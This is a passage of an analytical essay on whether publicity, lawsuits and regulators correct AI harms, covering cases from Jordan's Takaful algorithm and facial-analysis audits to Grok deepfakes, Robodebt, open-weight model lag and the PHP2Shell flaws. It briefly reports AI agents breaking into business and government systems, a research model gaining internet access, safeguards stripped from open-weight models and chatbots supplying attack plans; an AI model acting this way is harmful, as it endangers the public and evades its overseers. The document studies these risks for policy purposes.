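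Jordan launched Takaful, a cash aid programme, in May 2019 with World Bank funding. An algorithm ranks poor households by 57 indicators, which the government has declined to publish. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents in October 2021 and reported in June 2023 that the system wrongly disqualified people in need. By then, officials had stopped using the algorithm to set the size of payments because people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. When Johnson and colleagues wrote, officials were still using it to decide who received payments.

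Informal pressure led to a partial repair in Jordan, and no court forced anything further. Withdrawing such a system isn't always the right outcome, because a government with limited money for poor families has to choose among them somehow, and human officials can be unfair too. But families who are turned down still can't see the criteria, so they can't show that they were ranked wrongly.

### What sped up or blocked withdrawal

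Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that separate quick withdrawals from slow or failed ones. The most important for AI is probably whether the people harmed are users of the system or its subjects. Tessa's users could see what it told them and take a picture, but a family ranked by an algorithm never sees it at work. Early public notice and access for outside testers help for the same reason.

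Two more factors concern what the owner would lose. Some owners wanted the result that critics called a harm. A state that adopts a formula to cut Medicaid spending will not be surprised when care hours fall. Other owners had come to depend on the system. The charity could turn Tessa off, but when judges struck down care algorithms, officials had to quickly build a new process and train people to run it. For the same reason, a model that thousands of businesses have built products on would be far harder to withdraw than a charity's chatbot, though its developer might still be able to patch it.

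Campaigners can do more about visibility than about any other factor. Two weeks after an Associated Press story about tools that predict which children are at risk of mistreatment, Oregon decided to end its own four-year pilot of one. Embarrassment may not have been the only reason, because Senator Ron Wyden had contacted the department straight after the story to ask about racial bias. Complaints settled in private achieved less. When the video-call company Zoom heard that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, it replied only after a post about the problem went viral. It then moved the discussion to a private call, and the public never learned what it had promised.

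The last factor is the regulatory environment, where the evidence favours formal rules. Johnson and colleagues found that passing a new rule to ban a particular use of a technology took far less time and money than getting a court to apply an old law. Somerville, Massachusetts, banned its employees from using facial recognition before any such system was in use. The bans were narrow, and many were local. None covered the development of a system, which is where the summer's AI break-ins began.

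Even a successful campaign usually does not undo past harm. In most cases the owners did not review the algorithm's earlier decisions, so employers did not re-read the applications it had rejected. British exam boards were an exception in 2020, when they replaced every grade an algorithm had assigned. The product may also return under a new name or owner. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 the maker of another police product bought some of Geolitica's technology.

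### Responses in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers far more cases. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the organisation behind the system. Richards and colleagues looked at all 962 incidents and found tagged responses in 48, or 5 percent.

Only five of the 163 reports tagged as responses met the database's definition, which requires an official, public acknowledgement from whoever built or deployed the system. The other 158 were mostly reactions from parents, campaigners or legislators, or remarks that a spokesperson made when a journalist asked, often blaming a customer or supplier. Richards and colleagues also give the total as 64 in one place, but 163 must be right, because they state that 97 percent of the reports failed the definition, and with a total of 64 the figure would be 92 percent.

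The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, and a robot maker's report on a security robot that had run into a toddler. All promised to learn from what had happened, but none explained what would change.

This is a poor record of public accountability, but companies may have corrected more than 5 percent of the harms. A company can fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix somewhere the database's contributors don't look.

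More surprisingly, responses were less common when one known organisation had both built and deployed the system than when nobody knew who had built or deployed it. The first group made up 45 percent of all incidents but only 33 percent of those with a tagged response, while the second made up 9.4 percent of all incidents and 29 percent of those with a response. That is roughly 16 incidents with responses out of 430 for the known organisations, and 14 out of 90 for the unknown ones. Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable party to blame does not make a response more likely.

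I would be wrong to read this as showing that named firms behave worse than anonymous ones.

About 80 percent of the anonymous cases involve deepfakes. No known company can respond in these cases, so the tagged "responses" are other people's reactions. After someone circulated faked nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school in 2023, the editors tagged 21 responses from parents, the school, police and politicians. People seem to demand new laws most loudly when they have nobody to blame, but this doesn't show whether known companies fix the harms.

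Among the incidents with a known company and a response, seven involved a company that had harmed users of its own system. In three of them, authorities held the company to account, partly under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial. After Tay harmed users, Microsoft published a blog post, but when one of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. Where a business had built a product on another developer's language model, Richards and colleagues found no response from that developer.

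These numbers are tiny, come almost entirely from English-language reports, and depend on which incidents editors and reporters notice. It is plausible that firms take more care when the victim is powerful or the law applies, but the database is too limited to establish that pattern.

### Naming companies in public

A better way to test the effect of exposure is to measure a fault, publicise it, and measure it again. Researchers did this with facial analysis software between 2017 and 2019. In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products that guess whether a person in a photograph is male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. They used pictures of members of parliament, chosen so that women and people with darker skin were well represented. All three products were least accurate for darker-skinned women.

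The way the researchers released the results also mattered. They sent the findings to the companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them, and then named all three companies at once. This gave each company time to prepare a fix and reason to worry that its rivals would have one first.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The gap in this table is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups each product served worst and best.

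| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Days from notice to new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 66 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 189 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | None due |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | None due |

At the named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Amazon still misclassified 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos 22.50 percent. IBM updated its product the fastest but improved it the least.

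Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start, but later events make that less likely to be the whole explanation. After the 2019 study named Amazon, the company released an update. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several products on new photographs and found a gap of 0.50 points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.10 for Clarifai, which had not been through those audits. Amazon's two figures aren't strictly comparable because the photographs were different, but a fall from 31 points to 0.50 is hard to attribute to the choice of photographs. Kairos's chief executive said the research had inspired a new algorithm that the company released in October 2018, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

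No law required any of these companies to make its software equally accurate for everyone, so this correction was almost entirely informal. It is the best evidence for the premise, but it also shows how narrow a correction can be. *Saving Face* raises the possibility that audits only get companies to improve performance on the task the auditors tested. A 2019 US government study tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

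Outsiders could not rely on the companies' own figures either. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women after its update, whereas the repeat audit found 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 percent.

More accurate facial recognition software also did not address the objections of people who opposed police use of it. Three companies limited police access in June 2020, during mass protests over racial justice in the United States. IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Several cities had already banned police use, so the companies could see that more laws might follow.

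### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, people on the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot built into it, to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Grok posted the results in public, so this harm needed almost no discovering. The research group AI Forensics analysed posts from December 25 to January 1 and found that over half of the images of people showed them in "minimal attire". According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 81 percent were of people presenting as women, and 2 percent appeared to be 18 or younger. (Another AI model, Google's Gemini, estimated the ages.)

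Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, wrote to X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked. The European Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*).

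X gave way within days and said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns X, had meanwhile accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. If X had acted only out of shame, it would have had little reason to leave the function on in countries without such a law.

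Ofcom welcomed the change but continued to investigate "what went wrong" (Storey, *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*). Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented (CNA, *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*). In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform.

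The later fixes came out of dealings with the regulator. While gathering evidence, Ofcom discovered that X was showing some pornographic material to accounts that had not passed an age check, and X changed its systems. Grok's developer also stopped British users from making, viewing or sharing pornography with its image tools after discussions with Ofcom, Tabahriti reports in *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent*. Ofcom may have secured this change more by persuasion than by legal power, because it had warned that the law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

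Publicity brought regulators in within about two weeks, but most of the correction seems to have come from regulators' action or the prospect of it. Regulators were not especially fast. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on October 14, nine months after it began, with no decision on whether X had broken the law.

### The Character.AI lawsuit

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the app. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. She argued that the product was dangerous for children and that its makers had been negligent.

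Character.AI announced new safety measures as the suit became public, including a message pointing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. More families sued. In September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children, and in October California passed a law on such chatbots. Later that month, a year after its first measures, Character.AI announced a larger change. It said it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s by November 25, citing news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

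Publicity and legal pressure can't be neatly separated here, because most people heard about the death through the lawsuit. But the timing suggests that legal pressure was the main cause. The company made modest changes when the story was most visible, and made the drastic one, a ban on minors, after it had failed to get the case dismissed and the authorities had become involved. The settlement came too late to have caused the ban. California's law had not yet taken effect and did not require a ban, so the company went further than any rule obliged it to.

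The ban came 21 months after the boy's death. Because the case was settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. Other developers learned that such cases can be expensive, but got no public finding about which product features were at fault.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied an automated rule and used no machine learning. It is relevant here because its faults became public early, but the government continued it for years even though it was already unlawful.

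From 2016 the scheme compared the earnings people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the system divided that total by 26. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having earned an unreported A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The scheme then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

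Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. By the start of 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints, and volunteers had set up a website to collect them. That year a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling that the debts had no legal basis. The government did not stop the scheme or appeal the rulings, though an appeal might have produced a binding judgment. Instead it reworded its letters and made it easier to reach someone by phone.

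The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. It promised refunds the following year. The halt came nearly three years after the first wave of complaints and almost five years after the lawyers' advice. Informal pressure led to better letters and helped to find people willing to sue, but the litigation ended the scheme.

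When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the government's unlawful demands on about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion. That was roughly US$1.3 billion, which is above the usual threshold for large harm if all the cases are added together. The government had collected A$751 million, a little over US$500 million, which is below the threshold. Neither figure includes the distress, and a royal commission heard from families who linked suicides to the debts.

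Robodebt does not fully support either side. Exposure alone failed to correct the harm, but a binding law was in force throughout and did not prevent it, because the organisation breaking the law was the government. The scheme also had nearly every feature that Johnson and colleagues associate with slow withdrawal. The people affected were subjects of the system rather than its users, many could not afford a lawyer, and ministers were counting on the scheme to save more than a billion dollars.

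### Reputation and liability as motives

Damage to its reputation changes an organisation's behaviour only if it needs the goodwill of the people who are upset. An eating disorder charity can't survive if people with eating disorders think it is dangerous. IBM and Microsoft sell to businesses that would rather not buy a product the newspapers have called racist, and each knew that the other had been named too. X had less to fear from disapproval because its owner treats such criticism as a political attack. The Australian government could even hope that some voters would approve of chasing welfare debts.

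Liability can apply even when the victims are unpopular or the company doesn't care what people think, but it may not reach the developer. When Arkansas settled over its care algorithm, the state paid the full amount, while the algorithm's outside developer paid nothing and could go on supplying it elsewhere. The same could happen with a language model used by thousands of businesses if courts hold only the business that deployed it responsible. The size of the penalty also matters. Ofcom can threaten X with a fine of a tenth of its worldwide revenue, far more than the penalties in California's frontier AI law.

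Both motives also have to outweigh whatever the owner gains by carrying on, including any lead over competitors.

In practice, publicity and legal pressure are hard to separate. Newspaper stories bring in regulators and plaintiffs, and a company takes a bad story more seriously when it can imagine the story being used against it in court. Optimists can reasonably count most of these corrections as informal, since none rested on a binding rule written for AI. But apart from Tessa and the accuracy of facial analysis, the decisive pressure came from a court, a regulator or the fear of one. The record is therefore good evidence that AI-specific rules are not always necessary, but much weaker evidence for relying on exposure where no court or regulator can act on it. That may be the case when an unreleased model harms people who do not know what harmed them.

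## Why harm could arrive faster than correction

Two days after the screenshots appeared, the charity behind Tessa announced it would shut the chatbot down. The Australian government kept Robodebt going for nearly three years after the first wave of complaints. Whether a long delay is tolerable depends on how fast the harm grows and whether anyone can still switch the system off. Relying on informal correction means assuming that the fix will come before the harm is large and that the developer can still contain what it has released.

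### What delay costs when harm grows

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how growth changes the cost of delay. Suppose an AI system starts doing damage at a rate of r units a week, and this rate then grows continuously at a rate g. If somebody stops the harm after T weeks, the total damage by then is

r(e^(gT) − 1)/g

where e is a constant of about 2.718. T is the time to notice plus the time to correct. A unit can be anything countable, such as a death or a million dollars. If the damage starts at one unit a week and doubles every four weeks, r is 1 and g is about 0.173, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 4.

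| Weeks until the fix | Total damage if the rate doubles every four weeks | Total damage if the rate stays at one unit a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 13 | 49 | 13 |
| 26 | 517 | 26 |

Waiting twice as long to correct a steady harm doubles the damage, but waiting 26 weeks instead of 13 to correct the growing harm increases the damage more than tenfold. About half of the 517 units of damage over those 26 weeks occur in the last four, so even a late correction is worth speeding up.

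If each unit is a death, the total passes 50, the figure in the California and New York laws, just after week 13. Those laws also require the deaths to come from a single incident. If the harm starts ten times smaller, at one death every ten weeks, the total passes 50 at about week 26. Launching to a tenth of the users would therefore delay that point by about three months in this example.

Slower growth also helps, and it helps more as time passes. If the rate doubles every eight weeks instead of every four, the total after 26 weeks is 98 units instead of 517, and after a year it is about 1,000 instead of 47,000. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI diffuses slowly, g is small for most harms, and even clumsy correction arrives in time.

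Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police and about seven months to notice the January break-in. The delays did little damage because neither harm was growing. A harm growing at the rate in the table would have done about 27 units of damage in ten weeks and about 1,000 in seven months.

### Where the model fails

Real harms don't grow exponentially forever. A fraud, for example, eventually runs out of victims. People also usually notice a fast-growing harm sooner, so T is likely to be shorter when g is large. Both points suggest that the model overestimates the harm caused by delay. But in the model, the fix stops all the damage at once, which is too optimistic if people run their own copies of the system.

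The model fails completely for a harm that happens all at once, such as an attack that destroys a hospital network's records overnight. No smaller damage comes first to reveal the problem, and the harm is done before anyone can respond. People have to learn about the problem beforehand, from near misses and tests.

Near misses have been common. The Harvard Gazette reports that in 2026, AI agents built by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into hundreds of American and Australian business and government systems. But a near miss helps only if someone treats it as a warning, and OpenAI's on-call staff let tests continue after seeing an alert in June.

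Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a model helps a tester plan an attack, the developer knows it can do so, but if it doesn't help, the model may be harmless or the tester may not have found the right way to ask. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that even after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model to the public anyway. It could still have withdrawn the model if the doubts had proved justified, but not every developer can do that.

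### Open-weight models

A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want to exploit the fault will keep the old one. They can also remove most of the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that users can trivially disable external protections such as content filters. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that retraining a model to remove its safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, and that a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. So a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to consider the most harmful version anyone could make of it.

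How soon this becomes dangerous depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind and the best American one about six. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 sets of test questions and found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores.

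General scores matter less for large-scale harm than dangerous skills such as hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Casper, using a lag of about six months, expects an open-weight model to match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If so, a dangerous ability that a leading company keeps behind safeguards becomes available to everyone without them about six months later.

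Defenders of open-weight release reply that wide access also helps the people protecting systems, because more researchers can examine the models and find weaknesses. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, the company's investigators turned to an open-weight model when commercial ones refused to analyse the attack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that running the model themselves let the investigators keep the stolen credentials and attack records away from any outside AI provider, but cautions that the case does not show that releasing weights would have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted self-hosted model as a fallback. Its experience is a strong argument for giving defenders a capable model that won't refuse them, which does not require giving one to everybody.

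Another reply is that a single company achieves little by withholding a model if a competitor publishes a similar one a month later. This is true, and it weakens the case for blaming whoever publishes first, but it is no reason to expect less harm.

Technical protection may improve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports progress on models that resist learning harmful behaviour from a few examples. A determined attacker can use more examples, however, and the paper also reports that reliable techniques for defending open-weight models are less well studied than those for closed ones.

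The most persuasive reply is that, although nobody can recall the model, defenders can use the lag to repair whatever it might attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience depends on this. But publishing a repair can create a danger, because it shows attackers where the hole is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of the open-weight model GLM 5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at costs of around $1,000. A few months' head start therefore helps defenders much less if updates then take weeks to reach people.

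### Whether competition punishes restraint

A company could reduce many of these risks by working more slowly, but whether it does depends partly on who would pay for an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month's pause costs a company $1 billion in lost business and lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by two percentage points. The pause prevents $2 billion in expected damage, twice what it costs. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the pause saves it just $200 million, so it carries on. Competition makes this worse, because some of the lost business goes to rivals. Its leaders can also tell themselves that a pause would make the world less safe by giving a more careless company the lead.

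OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that companies can slow down. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

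OpenAI said the new precautions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, which addresses the mistake on-call staff made in June.

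OpenAI paused work again from September 20 to October 1, this time both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access.

No AI-specific rule is known to have required either pause, so companies can hold back despite competition. But both pauses followed incidents, and each lasted two weeks or less. Even on the lowest estimate, the best closed models are about three months ahead of the free ones. A company can stop for two weeks and keep most of that lead, whereas a six-month pause could use all of it. The pauses therefore show that a leading company will accept a small competitive loss after an incident, but they give little evidence about whether it would accept a large one as a precaution.

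Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a decision that the organisers of a public statement against the company cited in November, The Next Web reported. In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it did not need to, according to The Next Web. That may have been a sound judgment about its own models, but a company that didn't want to be the only one to stop would be expected to say the same, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

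Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the AI leaders who have urged a slowdown, according to the Harvard Gazette. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone. But calling for a general slowdown requires very little of a company until the others agree, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than OpenAI's two weeks without training.

Voluntary safety frameworks are supposed to help by committing a company in advance, before it knows what it would lose by stopping. OpenAI's framework partly did this in August, because its "Critical" level gave staff an existing reason to slow down, so they didn't have to come up with one under pressure. But a company can rewrite its commitment, as Anthropic did. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its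 legal duties, is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which contains the "Critical" level. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond current law. If a regulator can enforce only the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the promises that mattered most in August may still depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

### How much a clean record proves

Companies and legislators often point out that the feared disasters have not happened. In 2024, for example, members of Congress who opposed an earlier California bill wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Casper and colleagues collect several such statements and respond with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings before its fatal tenth launch.

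Nine safe launches in a row are weak evidence of safety. With 95 percent confidence, they rule out only risks of disaster above about 28 percent per launch, because at that risk there would still be a 5 percent chance of nine safe launches. The shuttle fleet eventually lost two craft in 135 missions, or about 1.5 percent. At that rate, nine launches in a row would all be safe 87 percent of the time.

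The same reasoning applies to AI. If we leave aside Minab, which is unresolved, there has been no clear case of large AI-caused harm in a single incident in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If such events happen at random at a steady rate, an average of more than about one every 16 months is unlikely. But four years is too short to tell whether the rate is one every three years or one every thirty. The rate is probably not steady, because models that can break into company networks on their own are new. Most of the four-year record is therefore evidence about weaker systems.

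A record free of disasters should count for something, because a government that acted on every disaster people can imagine would ban nearly everything. But the engineers in the Challenger case had warnings as well as a clean record, and the mistake was to let the record outweigh the warnings. For AI, the hundreds of breaches in 2026 are more informative than the lack of a disaster so far.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem on terrorism

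In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism in October 2026. Its threshold for a major attack matches the one in the state laws.

The paper concludes that it is not too late to prevent such an attack, and that the outcome depends largely on choices companies and governments are making now. Casper, a co-author, explained in the Harvard Gazette that a major attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. A developer that controls all access to its model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users. Casper thinks these measures together make a model very secure, though not perfectly so, and that the main danger comes from developers who don't or can't use them all.

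Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is more confident about cyberattacks, where recent models have shown what they can do, than about biological or chemical attacks, where there is less open research and there has been no major incident. He expects some harm eventually, because dangerous AI abilities have tended to spread widely once they exist.

A pre-mortem is a good way to find weak points, but it starts by assuming that the disaster has happened, so it cannot show that the disaster is likely. Casper's estimate should be treated as an expert's judgment.

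Some evidence suggests that the safeguards on closed models work less well in practice than Casper says they could. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tried to get attack plans out of four leading chatbots, and the office reported on November 18 that every one of them (Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini) had supplied a workable one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes this finding alongside interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said the group had used leading AI systems to improve its weapons and operations since 2023. The interviews were in summer 2025 and early 2026. If the accounts are accurate, this misuse went on for about two years before the interviewer learned of it, and the companies either did not notice or did not stop it.

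Even so, the article acknowledges that no such case has been a mass-casualty catastrophe. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with groups adopting whatever commercial tools are available. The Boko Haram interviews fit this description fairly well. A gradual effect leaves more time for correction than a sudden one but is harder to detect, because investigators would have to work out how many of a group's killings would not have happened without AI.

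In biology, direct experimental evidence contradicts the more alarming claims. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. A model that answers written questions well may still be little help to someone who has never handled laboratory equipment.

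This trial is better evidence than any written test of a model's knowledge, because it measured what people could do. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and the models it used are now more than a year old. Its participants were also novices, whereas Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4.6 concerned state programmes with trained staff and money. The result is a good reason to doubt that an untrained person with a 2025 chatbot could make a biological weapon, but it is much weaker evidence about what a trained group could do with a model from late 2026.

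### The PHP flaws

In one cybersecurity case, defenders used the most capable models first. PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in.

In 2024, a developer working for the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, had already found the problem behind one of the flaws. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, nobody had found a way to exploit it, the possible fixes risked breaking existing websites, and the security team could not agree on which to use. Work on a fix stalled for about two years.

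AI then made the flaw more dangerous. On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools at the foundation's request. By August 11 it had found a way to exploit the old flaw, and OpenAI's own researchers reported the same cause that day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* observes that one could argue the flaws would have stayed harmless without AI. That is possible, but relying on attackers never finding them would be risky.

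The repair took 71 days from that discovery, and the flaws stayed secret for nearly all of that time. On October 20 details leaked online, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day, to October 21. Calif accidentally published a video of the attack, and another company that had received the fix early released it too soon. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws against one of its decoy systems on October 17. It is unclear how the attacker knew about them.

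Attacks grew far faster after the announcement than in the model at the start of this section. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations that could not install the fix to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so, at least temporarily.

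Very few of the attempts seem to have worked. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation. An attacker needs to know how a particular server arranges its memory, which is hard to learn from outside without crashing the server. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. Other break-ins may still come to light, since attackers could have stolen passwords from servers before their owners installed the fix.

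The case supports the optimists in an important respect, because companies, volunteers and government agencies found and repaired a flaw in most of the web before criminals could make much use of it, apparently without any AI-specific rule requiring them to. But the attack was harder to carry out than people feared, so we can't credit the repair alone for the limited harm. The defenders also needed ten weeks of near-total secrecy. If a criminal group had found the flaw in August, it could have used those ten weeks to attack.

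They were also short of people. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. @IT reports that since July the security team has published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The foundation called the stalled repair a structural failure and is changing its procedures so that a majority can decide when developers disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find the PHP flaws. If Casper is right about the lag, an open-weight model will match it by around Christmas, and anyone will then be able to search for similar flaws in software that has even fewer people to repair it.

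## How likely forecasters think large harm is, and how soon

Four years without a clear disaster can't show whether large AI-caused harm will come every few years or every few decades. Several groups have instead asked people to estimate how likely such harm is. The estimates differ enormously, partly because the questions define harm differently, but the better estimates can help to judge whether harm or rules will come first.

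### The LEAP survey

The most useful figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which draws on a survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The panel has 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

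The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance, and the public's figure was 35 percent.

The death threshold is almost the one in the California and New York laws, but the damage threshold is a hundred times higher. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would count as large harm under the usual threshold but not in this survey, which is a reason to think the chance of large harm is higher than 62 percent. On the other hand, the survey's "AI-driven event" does not have to take one of the forms listed in the laws. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a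 weapon. (Anyone who counts military systems has to decide whether the Minab strike already qualifies.)

The survey also asked when the event would happen, if it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that the event happens at all, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31 percent by 2035. These overall figures are approximate because the medians being multiplied may come from different people.

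These dates are close to what a constant rate would give. If events arrive at random at a yearly rate a, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−at)

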